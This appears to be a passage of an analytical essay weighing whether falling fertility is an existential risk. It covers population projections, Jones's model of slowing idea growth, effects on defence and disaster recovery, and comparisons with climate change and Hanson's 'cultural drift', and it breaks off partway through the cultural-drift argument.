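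The dates also depend on details of the method. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each country's fertility moves towards the long-run level by 3% every five years and that life expectancy eventually reaches 100. With a long-run level of 1.2 children per woman, the world population falls to a billion in 2340 and half a billion by 2380. Births fall to 10 million a year around 2370, ninety years later than in the table.

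Spears and his colleagues also calculated that if fertility starts to return to replacement in 2125, the population will eventually settle at about eight billion. If the return starts in 2175, the population will settle at between two and four billion, depending on how low fertility went first. A fifty-year delay could therefore reduce the eventual population by half or more, and replacement fertility alone would never reverse that loss.

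### From ten billion people to one

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, carried the decline to its end in a post quoted in *Declining fertility rates* (2023). If each generation is *r* times the size of the last, a population of *N* falls to a single person after

generations = ln *N* ÷ ln(1/*r*)

Hanson started from ten billion people and used generations of 25 years. If women have one child each, every generation is half as large as the last, and the formula gives 33.2 generations, or 830 years. At 1.4 children, roughly the average in rich countries, each generation is 0.7 times as large as the last, which gives 64.6 generations, or about 1,610 years. Hanson's figure is 1,660 years, exactly twice 830. A ratio of 0.707 would give that result, so he probably rounded.

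Hanson considers extinction unlikely, though he thinks the risk deserves attention. Geruso and Spears say there is "something sily" about extending the projected decline to the last couple. The projection assumes that fertility stays constant for at least eight centuries, but the world's fertility has more than halved since 1950. Spears and colleagues add that demographers did not design the cohort-component method for very small populations. People in scattered villages of a few hundred might not behave much like people in Seoul today.

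A few researchers do treat extinction as a forecast. Swanson and Tayman, both experienced demographers, think humanity could be extinct by 2394 if the current decline in birth rates continues. They found that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assumed it would fall by another 7.5% every five years. That would leave 2.8 billion people in 2124 and 360 million in 2174.

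This assumes much more than continued low fertility. After a century of such falls, the ratio would be about a fifth of today's, or the equivalent of roughly half a child per woman. After two centuries, it would be equivalent to about a tenth of a child. No country has come close to that, and five years of data, some from the pandemic, give no reason to expect that the whole world will.

Dougan makes the less extreme assumption that fertility levels off at about 1.35 children per woman, which would leave ten million people in 2549 and fewer than 10,000 soon after the year 3000. He calls extinction the only plausible scenario because he thinks continued growth is extremely unlikely, can't see what would make the population stabilise, and finds no evidence that it would fall and then rise again. But not knowing what would raise fertility within a thousand years is a poor reason to believe that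 nothing will. He also has to assume that people facing extinction would refuse to use technology to produce more children.

### The record so far

There is good evidence that low fertility lasts for decades. The total fertility rate for a single year can mislead because it dips when women postpone having children and recovers when they later have them. Geruso and Spears therefore use completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Among women born since 1950, this average has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable statistics, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. It is 1.8 in Canada, 1.7 in Scotland, 1.5 in Taiwan and 1.4 in Japan.

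The record of zero recoveries in 27 countries is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the countries were independent trials, each with a 5% chance of recovery, none would recover about a quarter of the time. They aren't independent, since they share technology, culture and economic conditions. The record is also short. Women born after about 1980 have not yet completed their families, so it covers about thirty birth years, barely more than one generation. None of these countries has been through anything like the long depopulation whose effects are in question.

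Fertility in Sweden had local peaks in 1715, 1822, 1901, 1946 and 1991, each lower than the one before. So fertility can rise for a while without reversing a three-century decline.

No known mechanism would make fertility settle at two, although many people expect it to. No one chooses the national average, which results from couples' separate decisions. Geruso and Spears imagine nine women who average 1.66 children. One has none, two have one, five have two and one has three. If three of them had one child fewer, the average would drop to 1.33, and if four had one more, it would rise to 2.1. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick similarly point out that small changes in family size can move a country from 1.8 to 1.3, and they say nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. They expect at most a small rebound as people have children they had postponed, with East Asia staying near 1, Latin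 America around 1.2 and northern Europe perhaps near 1.5.

Geruso and Spears (2026) call persistently low fertility "a likely future" in a later review of the evidence, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. They add that government incentives can change annual fertility figures considerably without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Marois and Lutz (2026) also doubt that fertility will recover, but are much less alarmed in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*.

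In the best-known estimate, from 2023, the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková gave a 90% chance that world fertility would still be below replacement in 2300. Their median forecast for that year is 1.72 children per woman.

### Would the Amish save us?

The strongest argument against extinction is that some groups have far more children than average. Alexander makes this argument, half in jest, in an appendix to his Astral Codex Ten post. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, have about seven children per family. Their population doubles every twenty years, and few of them leave. If this continues, the United States will have 450 million Amish by 2250, along with 100 million Orthodox Jews, whose population is growing almost as fast.

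A group like this can start very small. Suppose that ten million people in a world of ten billion belong to a group in which each generation is 20% larger than the last, while each generation of everyone else is 30% smaller. The world's population falls for fourteen generations, or about 350 years, to just below 200 million. Then it grows again, because most people now belong to the growing group. Low birth rates could cause extinction only if every group either stayed below replacement or lost so many of its children to other groups that it shrank anyway.

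Now suppose that a quarter of the group's children leave each generation and adopt everyone else's habits. The group is then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.75, or 0.9, each generation, so it shrinks too. The argument therefore depends on whether high-fertility groups keep their birth rates high and whether their children stay in the group.

Geruso and Spears think high-fertility groups will neither keep their fertility high nor keep all their children in the group. They say high fertility once meant six children per woman and now means 2.5. They compared sixteen groups in India, divided by education, region and religion, and found that fertility is falling in all of them, the gaps between them are narrowing, and several are already below two. Children also often abandon their parents' way of life. Geruso and Spears cite research by Tom Vogl, who found that where average fertility is below three, differences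 between families raise the next generation's fertility by only about 4%. That would lift a rate of 1.66 children per woman to 1.73, still well below replacement. They also doubt that a group of hundreds of millions, spread far beyond its traditional home, could enforce the customs of a small village.

These are good reasons to doubt that high-fertility groups will prevent a decline, but weaker reasons to expect that no such group will survive for a thousand years. India's sixteen groups are large and open to outside influence, while the Amish deliberately limit it. Alexander reports that Amish fertility has barely changed and that few members leave. But his extrapolation is no more reliable than the demographers'. If the Amish kept doubling every twenty years after 2250, there would be more than 14 billion of them by 2350.

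Raftery and Ševčíková cite a more careful attempt, Warren's 2015 simulation of a small group with consistently very high fertility. Such a group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. Even if this began now, the effect would still be modest in 2300.

Geruso and Spears use this result to argue against the hope of rescue, and it does weaken that hope for the next three centuries. But seven centuries is less than the 830 years in Hanson's faster scenario and less than half of the 1,610 in his slower one. In Dougan's projection, a million people are left in 2700. If Warren is even roughly right, a great many people from large families would also be alive then.

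### Social science or futurism?

In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a review of *After the Spike*, the political scientist Dave Karpf rejects long-range population forecasting as futurism dressed up as social science. He knows of no prediction by an economist that has held up over a hundred years, and thinks nobody can forecast what families will want in the 22nd century. He asks readers to imagine 2175, when the population has fallen from ten billion to about four billion and there are far more buildings than people need. He says it is at least plausible that people would respond to the extra space by having slightly more children.

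In a passage of their book that Karpf quotes, Geruso and Spears claim only that if birth rates fall below two children per woman worldwide and stay there, the population will shrink exponentially. They are certain of the logic but not that birth rates will stay low. Spears and colleagues likewise say that their long-term projections show only what would follow from a given fertility rate.

This answers the charge that they treat a calculation as a prediction. But a conditional claim can't make depopulation a serious risk unless the condition is reasonably likely, and for that the book relies on Raftery and Ševčíková's 90%. Karpf is right that much of the argument depends on this estimate, and right to be wary of it. *Dimensions of global population projections* recounts that in 2004 the UN published projections to 2300 in which all the fertility assumptions were very close to replacement.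 Within only about twenty years, experts came to consider a very different long-run future normal, and they could change their minds again, in either direction.

Karpf's claim that waiting does little harm is less convincing. He contrasts birth rates with climate change, where every year of emissions makes the problem harder, and says low fertility today doesn't prevent later generations from choosing larger families. That's true, but those generations will be smaller, so the same choice will produce fewer children. *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem* (2026) gives a simple model in which 26 years of one-child families permanently halve the population, even though fertility then returns to replacement. Wolfgang Lutz and other demographers have also warned of a "low fertility trap", in which customs, jobs and housing adapt to small families and make large ones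 harder to choose.

Karpf also points out that Elon Musk gave $10 million to support Geruso and Spears's research in 2021. The gift is worth knowing about because Musk feels strongly about birth rates, but it doesn't affect whether the projections are correct.

### Extinction through low birth rates alone

The statistical record can't rule out extinction through low fertility. Suppose there is a 90% chance that fertility stays below replacement until 2300, and the same chance for every later period of that length. The probability of it staying there would then be about 73% for 830 years and about 54% for 1,610 years. Someone who trusted those numbers would rank depopulation above almost every other threat.

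Raftery and Ševčíková's estimate is for the world's average fertility, which can stay below replacement for centuries while a minority grows. Humanity survives as long as one group somewhere sustains itself, and over many generations that group makes up more and more of the total. Extinction also requires that no government, religion or new technology raises fertility at any time in a thousand years, even after most towns have emptied. If a few thousand people returned to replacement fertility, that might be enough to prevent it.

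So depopulation alone is not a plausible route to extinction, though it isn't strictly impossible. A very large decline is plausible. With fertility at Europe's present level of about 1.5, the projections by Spears and colleagues show the population falling to a billion around 2400, long before Warren's high-fertility group would have much effect. For that to happen, average fertility would only have to stay near the level many demographers already expect.

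## What a shrinking population would do to progress and safety

Depopulation could do serious harm long before it threatened human extinction. A world that had shrunk from ten billion people to one billion might have almost stopped inventing things and might be worse at defending itself.

### Why ideas depend on numbers

Economists call ideas "nonrival" because, unlike bread, they don't get used up. Geruso and Spears borrow the Stanford economist Charles Jones's example of Pythagoras's theorem, which any number of builders can use to lay out a right angle. A single discovery can therefore serve ten billion people as well as ten million. A larger population will usually make more discoveries, so its members can be richer on average and not only in total.

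Larger economies also allow more specialisation. Geruso and Spears expect a much smaller world could still make toasters. But it would have far fewer molecular biologists, so they doubt anyone can be sure it would develop something like the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

Parents pay much of the cost of raising a child, but most of the benefit from anything the child discovers goes to other people. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) includes this effect in a model where couples have fewer children than would be best for everyone. Jones notes that other models of the same kind can give the opposite result.

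### Living standards on an emptying planet

Jones begins with a simpler model, in which the population just keeps falling. *A* is the stock of ideas and *N* is the number of people. Income per person rises in proportion to *A*. (Jones allows for a power of *A* but sets the power to one in his examples.) He makes two assumptions:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

*N* = *N*₀ × e^(−*ηt*)

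Here *t* is time in years, *η* is the rate at which the population falls, *N*₀ is the initial population and *α* is a constant. If *λ* is below one, people partly duplicate each other's discoveries. *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the stock of ideas grows. When *β* is 3, doubling the stock cuts the growth rate to an eighth for the same number of people.

The result follows in three steps:

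1. At the start, the stock of ideas is *A*₀ and grows at the rate *g* = *αN*₀^*λ* ÷ *A*₀^*β*.
2. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by *A*^*β* and integrating gives (*A* ÷ *A*₀)^*β* = 1 + (*βg* ÷ *λη*) × (1 − e^(−*ληt*)).
3. As time passes, e^(−*ληt*) shrinks towards zero, so *A* levels off at *A*₀ × (1 + *βg* ÷ *λη*)^(1/*β*).

Suppose that *g* and *η* are both 1% a year, *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3. Living standards then rise to a ceiling of the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times today's level, and stay there while the population dwindles. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. If *λ* is 0.75 and *β* is 2, the ceiling is about 1.91 times today's level. He takes both pairs of values for *λ* and *β* from studies of how research productivity has fallen.

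The ceiling is easy to see when *λ* is 1. A population that falls by 1% a year will do only as much work in its entire future as today's population would do in a hundred years. It can therefore never discover more than a steady population would in the next century. The table applies Jones's equation to both cases, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.

| Years from now | Shrinking population, as a share of today's | Its income per person (today = 1) | Its growth per year | Income per person if population stays steady | Growth per year if population stays steady |
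|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.43 | 0.13% | 1.59 | 0.25% |
| 200 | 14% | 1.53 | 0.04% | 1.91 | 0.14% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.57 | 0.01% | 2.15 | 0.10% |

Growth slows in both worlds because ideas get harder to find, but income in the steady world has no ceiling.

Europe's present fertility of 1.5 children per woman would eventually shrink its population by roughly 1% a year. With 1.8 children, income would level off at about twice today's level, and with 1.2, at only about 40% above today's. By Jones's formula, half of the 59% gain would come within about fifty years. He puts the halfway point at 85 to 133 years, but those figures fit a population falling by 0.5% a year, not the 1% in his example.

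The Yale economist Samuel Kortum questioned whether any of this would be a disaster when he discussed Jones's paper at the Hoover Institution. Kortum (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, found it wistful to imagine the last million people on Earth, but wasn't sure he cared if they were "only 2.7 times richer than us". (The 2.7 comes from a version of the model in which ideas don't get harder to find.) His doubt is reasonable, because people who are permanently 59% richer than we are don't need rescuing. The ceiling is dangerous only if they need new ideas to survive, or if people forget old ones.

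Jones's model leaves out the loss of existing knowledge. He says living standards would eventually fall if knowledge disappeared at a constant rate. He mentions the economist Michael Kremer's account of Tasmania, whose technology declined over thousands of years, and of nearby Flinders Island, whose small population died out. Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole. A world of a hundred million people with libraries and computers would lose knowledge much more slowly than a small island without writing, though written instructions don't replace people who know how to run a chip factory.

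### Waiting too long

In the fuller version of Jones's model, people divide their time between working and raising children. A planner who considers the children's future ideas can choose a higher birth rate than couples would. Jones assumes that the population would fall by 0.5% a year without the planner.

If the planner acts while productivity is still growing by 1% a year, or even 0.25%, the population and its income can both grow for ever, eventually at 1.16% and 0.43% a year. If she waits until productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1%, even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge for each person that the ideas of a few extra children would add almost nothing, and raising them no longer seems worthwhile. In Jones's equations, starting from growth of 1%, this point of no return is about 240 years away, when 30% of the population would be left.

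Even after the trap's "point of no return", people in the model could still have more children. The planner decides against it because of how much Jones assumes people value having descendants relative to consumption. She might well decide differently on the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including that of additional people. Jones says his results are "not a forecast", and that high-fertility groups, much longer lives or research by AI could each prevent the trap.

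### If research is getting harder anyway

Scott Alexander accepts that fewer people will have fewer ideas, but on Astral Codex Ten he argues the difference would hardly matter. The number of researchers has grown about tenfold since the early 1900s, while science has moved no faster. He infers that science needs ten times as many researchers every century to keep up the same pace. He thinks that without population growth, innovation in 2100 might run at 10% of today's rate, and a 30% smaller population would lower that to 7%. He admits the tenfold figure is "probably way off".

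Jones's equation supports Alexander on a 30% decline. With the values in the table, a steady population 30% smaller than today's would have about 8% less income per person after a century than one of today's size. The UN's low projection for 2100 is about 31% below its central one, so 30% is a fair measure of the possible shortfall this century. The loss would be even smaller than 8% because the gap would open slowly.

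Later declines could be much larger. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that Thailand's population would fall 97% in 200 years, from 63 million to 2 million, at its current fertility of 0.8 and without immigration. In Geruso and Spears's projections, world births fall by about 86% by 2345 if fertility settles at 1.66, or by 2240 if it settles at 1.2. Losing nine-tenths of the population would slow science about as much as a century of increasing difficulty does in Alexander's model.

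Ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, and a smaller population uses those up more slowly. Jones's equation allows for this, but Alexander's rule makes ideas harder to find simply as time passes. He could answer that by 2345 his rule would have cut innovation to less than a thousandth of today's rate even with a steady population, so the number of people left would hardly matter. Under Jones's equation, however, the steady world in the table is still growing at a tenth of today's rate after 300 years and is 37% richer than the shrinking one. Alexander is probably right about this century but wrong about the much deeper declines that could follow.

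The number of researchers also depends on who gets the chance to become one. In Crooked Timber's *Will Fewer Kids mean Fewer Scientists* (2025), the economist John Quiggin points out that billions of young people, especially girls, don't get the education they would need. On his website, Quiggin (2025) guesses that the world has about three million active researchers, or about 0.04% of the population. A world of one billion people would have as many if 0.3% of them were researchers. According to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones himself has raised the possibility of finding "new Einsteins" among people whom poverty or discrimination kept out of research.

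Raising the share of people who do research could delay stagnation for a long time, but the share can't keep rising for ever. If it rose eightfold immediately, Jones's ceiling would rise from 1.59 times today's income to about 2.9 times, but it would still be a ceiling. Jones makes a similar point about education. Sixteen years of schooling can give every generation the same high level of skill, but nobody has shown that it makes each generation more skilled than the last.

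The evidence hardest for pessimists to explain comes from countries that are already ageing. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found that countries and regions with lower birth rates have more patents for labour-saving technology and faster productivity growth. They think that employers who can't find young workers invest in ways to do without them. To check that low birth rates were the cause, they compared countries that lost different numbers of people in the Second World War. Fewer young people, rather than a smaller total population, explained the effect.

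This is a good reason to doubt that ageing makes a country stagnate. It is weaker evidence about a shrinking world, because Japan can use ideas from America and India, but the world has nowhere to import ideas from. The effect may also fade if fertility stays low but constant, because the proportion of young people eventually stops falling and employers have no new shortage to respond to. MIT's summary of the research leaves open whether China's investment in robots will offset its falling population.

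### A pause of several centuries

Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick name slow growth as the main economic consequence of low fertility. They conjecture that modern life itself lowers fertility by making it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. Since fertility has fallen in poor countries too, slower growth alone probably wouldn't raise it again.

They found that births have fallen most among poorer and less educated women, so the families that now produce most researchers may shrink more slowly than the rest of the population. But the supply of undiscovered talent that Quiggin's reply depends on would shrink faster.

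An economy can also shrink while each person in it gets richer. If the population falls by 1% a year and income per person rises by 0.3%, total output falls by about 0.7%, but the national debt doesn't fall with it. In an EconTalk podcast interview summarised by The Freedom Frequency, Fernández-Villaverde warned that debts would become harder to service and that retired voters would favour pensions and health care over roads, schools and defence. He also told Works in Progress that low fertility has good aspects. Budget pressure could weaken a society's defences before any shortage of inventors does, because populations age before they shrink.

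In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson predicts a more abrupt change. He expects an economic decline and an "innovation pause" of several centuries, starting in about forty years. The population would fall, then rise again through the growth of insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Groups that resist new technology usually lose wealth and power, but they would lose little while nobody was inventing much. Hanson compares the growth of these groups with the rise of fertile Christian communities in a declining Roman Empire, and expects the new majority to discard many of our values.

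Jones's equation suggests that growth would slow gradually instead of pausing. After forty years of a 1% annual population decline, growth would be about a third of its starting rate. The world's population may not peak until the 2050s or later, so a halt in the 2060s would need some cause beyond a shortage of people. Hanson thinks a shrinking economy would itself stop innovation, but the post doesn't explain how. If the insular groups in his prediction refuse to innovate, the population could recover fully without research recovering.

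In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that a long stagnation, even a comfortable one, could leave humanity stuck at a stage when it has invented ways to destroy itself but not adequate protection. If this stage carried, for example, a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be 18% over a hundred years. If slower research stretched the stage to three hundred years, the total risk would be 45%.

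This calculation assumes that the danger comes from each year spent with existing technology, as it does with nuclear weapons. But some dangers come from new discoveries. If every major discovery had the same small chance of being fatal, slowing discoveries down would spread that risk over more years without adding to it, and stopping them altogether would remove it. MacAskill's worry is therefore strongest if population decline starts to slow progress after the worst weapons exist but before the defences do. This seems quite possible, but nobody can know when the defences would have arrived.

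### What it costs to stop an asteroid

Some defences cost the same however many people they protect. Geruso and Spears imagine an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody pays to deflect it. If average incomes are equal, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on ten million. The larger population could pay with little sacrifice, while the smaller one might fail to pay in time.

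The arithmetic is correct, but ten million is a very small population. With a billion people, a 1% tax would raise as much as the 0.1% tax on ten billion, and frightened people could easily manage that. Even in Dougan's projection that ends in extinction, the population doesn't fall to ten million until 2549.

Asteroids are also a weak example because natural disasters are a small part of existential risk. Ord's upper limit for all natural hazards is one in 2,000 per century, and it already reflects a long past in which there were probably fewer than ten million people and no rockets. Even if a small future population were just as helpless, that would add less than 0.05 percentage points of risk per century.

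The argument works better for dangers that people create. Ten million people would need to do about as much research to design a vaccine against an engineered virus as ten billion would. Companies may also choose not to develop medicines for a small market. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics this century at one in thirty, more than sixty times his upper limit for the risk from natural hazards. If a smaller population would be noticeably worse at responding to engineered pandemics, that would matter far more than being worse at dealing with asteroids.

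A larger population is also harder to wipe out. As the RAND team noted, a disease that killed 99.99% of today's people would leave more than 800,000 alive. In a world of 100 million, it would leave 10,000, scattered in groups that might be too small or too far apart to recover.

### Fewer people, fewer weapons

Geruso and Spears consider only threats that would arrive whatever the size of the population, and say in a footnote that they ignore threats that may become more or less likely when more people are alive. The threats they leave out include AI, engineered pandemics and others that people create, which account for almost all of the one-in-six existential risk that Ord estimates for this century.

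A smaller population might create fewer such threats, because it would have fewer scientists to invent new weapons and fewer people who might use them. If it lowered the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, the reduction would be about seven times the entire risk from natural hazards, based on Ord's figures.

Humanity may get little of this benefit, because dangerous ideas are nonrival too. Once somebody has worked out how to make a weapon, a falling birth rate won't make the instructions disappear. Nuclear weapons already exist, and the population will probably stay above seven billion until at least 2100, so depopulation will come too late to prevent any weapon that scientists invent this century.

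A smaller population might still include fewer people willing to use such a weapon. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. A world of ten billion contains 10,000 of them, and a world of one billion 1,000. If both worlds have the same vaccines and detection systems, the smaller one is safer. If each new virus needs a new defence, the smaller world has fewer attackers but also fewer people to stop them, and it isn't obvious which effect matters more.

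A smaller population is supposed to relieve pressure on the environment. Kuruc (2026) argues in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that the gains are far smaller than most people believe. But this has little bearing on weapons. Fewer people might invent fewer dangerous technologies, and that remains a serious objection to treating depopulation as a threat to safety. The strength of the objection depends on which dangers people will already have created when the population starts to fall.

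### Recovering from a disaster with few children

Low fertility could also make it harder to recover from another catastrophe. Suppose a disaster reduced the population to one billion, its size in about 1800. If women then had four children each who survived to adulthood, the world would be back to eight billion in three generations. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report by CEARCH, a research group that looks for promising causes for donors, argues that this is unlikely because customs would outlast the disaster. A young woman in a rich country who had planned to have one or two children wouldn't then want five.

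Births would probably rise somewhat, since contraceptives and pensions would be harder to get. But if the survivors rebuilt quickly, using books and machines that people in 1800 didn't have, fertility would soon fall again. The population would peak far below ten billion and then shrink, leaving people with less time and fewer researchers to find an answer to low fertility. If the survivors rebuilt slowly, they might eventually have large families again, but growing from one billion back to eight would take about 2,000 years at the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500.

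The report also warns that the societies with enough children to recover might be authoritarian, torn by conflict or restrictive towards women, and that their values could then last a very long time. It concludes that preventing near-existential catastrophes should rank alongside preventing existential ones.

That conclusion goes too far, because nobody has seen how a modern population behaves after losing most of its members, and the argument relies heavily on present customs surviving an event that would change almost everything else. In a reply to a reader, the report's author accepts that a high-fertility group would be more likely to take over after a catastrophe, when survivors would be more open to new beliefs. He also thinks low fertility wouldn't literally cause extinction, because if the population fell to the thousands, nobody could maintain an industrial society, life would come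 to resemble ancient times, and the population would begin to grow again.

Still, the report is right that low fertility can make disasters more harmful. A population with high fertility can recover from a disaster that kills most people, but one with low fertility may keep shrinking for generations afterward, leaving it smaller and weaker when the next disaster comes.

### Existential risk or risk factor?

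Depopulation is better described as a risk factor than an existential risk, because in almost every scenario where it could end humanity's prospects, something else would also have to go wrong, such as a pandemic, a war or the loss of vital knowledge.

The main exception is permanent stagnation. If a dwindling population never resumed either growth or discovery, humanity would lose most of what it might have achieved, which would count as an existential catastrophe. Jones's equation describes such a future. But that future lasts only as long as fertility stays low in every group large enough to matter, and the recovery that Hanson and CEARCH both describe would end it. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how long and unpleasant the interval before recovery would be. A humanity that repeatedly industrialised, shrank and started again might never get much further than we have, but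 we can only speculate about whether that cycle would continue for ever.

How much depopulation adds to total existential risk depends heavily on the period. By Ord's test, it probably adds very little over the coming century. Even in the UN's low projection, the world has seven billion people in 2100, about as many as in 2011, and they would be at most a few per cent poorer than a larger population would have been. Ageing may strain government budgets in the meantime, but no one has shown that this would make an existential catastrophe much more likely.

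In the 23rd and 24th centuries, the population could be a tenth of today's, and the effect might be substantial. A smaller population would probably increase the risk if the world still faced man-made dangers that needed constant new defences. It might reduce the risk if the greatest danger still came from new inventions.

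## Climate change and cultural drift

Population decline might rank below AI because all slow risks do, or because of something specific to birth rates. Applying the same criteria to two other slow risks, climate change and cultural drift, helps show which explanation is right. Scientists have studied climate change for decades. Cultural drift, a term from Robin Hanson, is a much less familiar danger, and he regards low fertility as its main symptom.

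### How warming could become a catastrophe

The world is about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments also carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they meet their net-zero targets as well.

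Climate change could most directly cause an existential catastrophe by warming the Earth so much that nobody survived. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he doesn't expect this to happen, but he couldn't rule it out as firmly as he had hoped. A paper in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide could boil away the oceans and leave Earth like Venus, though Ord was wary of relying on a single paper. A "moist greenhouse", which might add 40°C, probably can't happen either, but scientists are less sure. Frozen ground and methane deposits under the sea each hold far more carbon than people have emitted so far. Releasing all the carbon in the seabed deposits might warm the world by 9 to 13°C, though scientists expect any large release to take many centuries.

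A second danger is that crop failures could destabilize governments. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the chance of the four regions that grow most of the world's maize losing more than a tenth of production in a given year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. If several harvests failed together, exporting countries might ban sales to protect their own people, prices could soar elsewhere, and a weak government with nuclear weapons could fall. The paper compares this kind of spreading failure to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It adds that a hotter world might also be less able to recover from other disasters, such as a nuclear war.

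### Why Ord ranks it far below AI

Ord puts the existential risk from climate change this century at one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. He looked at models with up to 20°C of warming and found that substantial areas would still be habitable, especially near coasts and on high plateaus such as Tibet. He argues that civilisation would be possible even on a planet with a third of Earth's land. He knows of no plausible way for warming to cause extinction or a permanent collapse, so his one in 1,000 mostly covers mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet. He can describe a mechanism for AI, with a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

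His point about habitable land is a good answer to the fear that the whole planet will become too hot, but not to the fear that people with somewhere to live will starve or fight. Famine and war would be existential, however, only if the survivors never recovered. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. That would leave about six billion people alive. Their evidence therefore supports treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk more than as an existential risk, a term they avoid because they find its usual definition too ambiguous.

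Climate change may matter more as a risk factor than as a direct risk. Ord guessed that the threat of war between great powers adds about one in sixty to existential risk this century. If warming were responsible for a tenth of that (an invented figure), it would add one in 600 through war alone, more than Ord's estimate of the direct risk. Even if warming were responsible for all of the risk added by the threat of war, its total contribution would still be less than a fifth of his estimate for AI.

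### Are the worst cases neglected?

Kemp and his co-authors reply that nobody should be confident in low estimates, because scientists have hardly studied the worst cases. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had published fourteen special reports, none of them on catastrophic warming. Kemp's group attributes this gap to the Paris Agreement's targets, which drew research towards warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, and to a scientific culture in which researchers try not to seem alarmist.

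In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that researchers should study catastrophic climate scenarios but think that scientists and the public already overemphasise them. Their main example is RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that climate researchers used heavily. Kemp's group had defended it as the closest match to cumulative emissions so far, while accepting that cheap renewable energy might change that. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) maintained that catastrophic risks are plausible and neglected.

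The critics have turned out to be right about emissions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. They now consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible, but they don't give probabilities for the new scenarios and accept that the future could fall outside the range.

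Extreme warming is still possible, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3°C, but Kemp's group cites an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* therefore warns that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100, even though the new highest scenario has lower emissions than the old one.

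Some catastrophic forecasts now look too early. Kemp and his co-authors expected about two billion people to live by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Their scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming in about 2070, three decades before UNEP expects it under current policies. It also assumes fairly rapid population growth, which now looks less likely.

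Both sides may be right about neglect, because the ranking depends on how broadly one defines the problem, as it does with malaria and "global health". Climate change as a whole gets a great deal of attention, but there is little research on how it might bring down states. Scientists can run many simulations of a very hot world without asking how its governments would behave.

### A measured cause and a known remedy

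Climate change is the best understood of the slow risks. Scientists know that greenhouse gases cause it and can estimate how much warming each year's emissions add. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, by UNEP's figures. The remedy is to emit less, and governments have negotiated how to do that under a UN convention for more than thirty years.

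There is some evidence that the remedy works. Van Vuuren and his colleagues give cheaper renewables and the emergence of climate policy as two of their reasons for dropping emissions as high as RCP8.5's from their scenarios. Donald Trump instead treated the retirement of RCP8.5 as proof that the UN's projections had been wrong, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, though a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop, as Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) notes. The projection did not fall again in 2026.

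The response to climate change is still far too weak to meet the Paris targets. In UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, but emissions have to be 18% lower in 2030 than in 2025. Current pledges would cut them by 5% to 8%. People have had decades of warning, a clear cause and a remedy, and have reacted only in part. This weakens the case for dismissing population decline on the grounds that people will have plenty of time to react.

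### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson thinks low birth rates are a sign that the process which made humanity successful has broken down. His argument, in *Our Big Oops*, goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity's great advantage is that people copy one another's behaviour. Groups with useful habits spread, groups with harmful ones failed, and so cultures improved even when nobody understood why a habit worked.
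2. This process needs many different cultures and strong pressure on the bad ones. It also needs surroundings and customs to change slowly enough for selection to keep up, much as a driver with slow reactions can stay on a straight road but not on a winding one at high speed.
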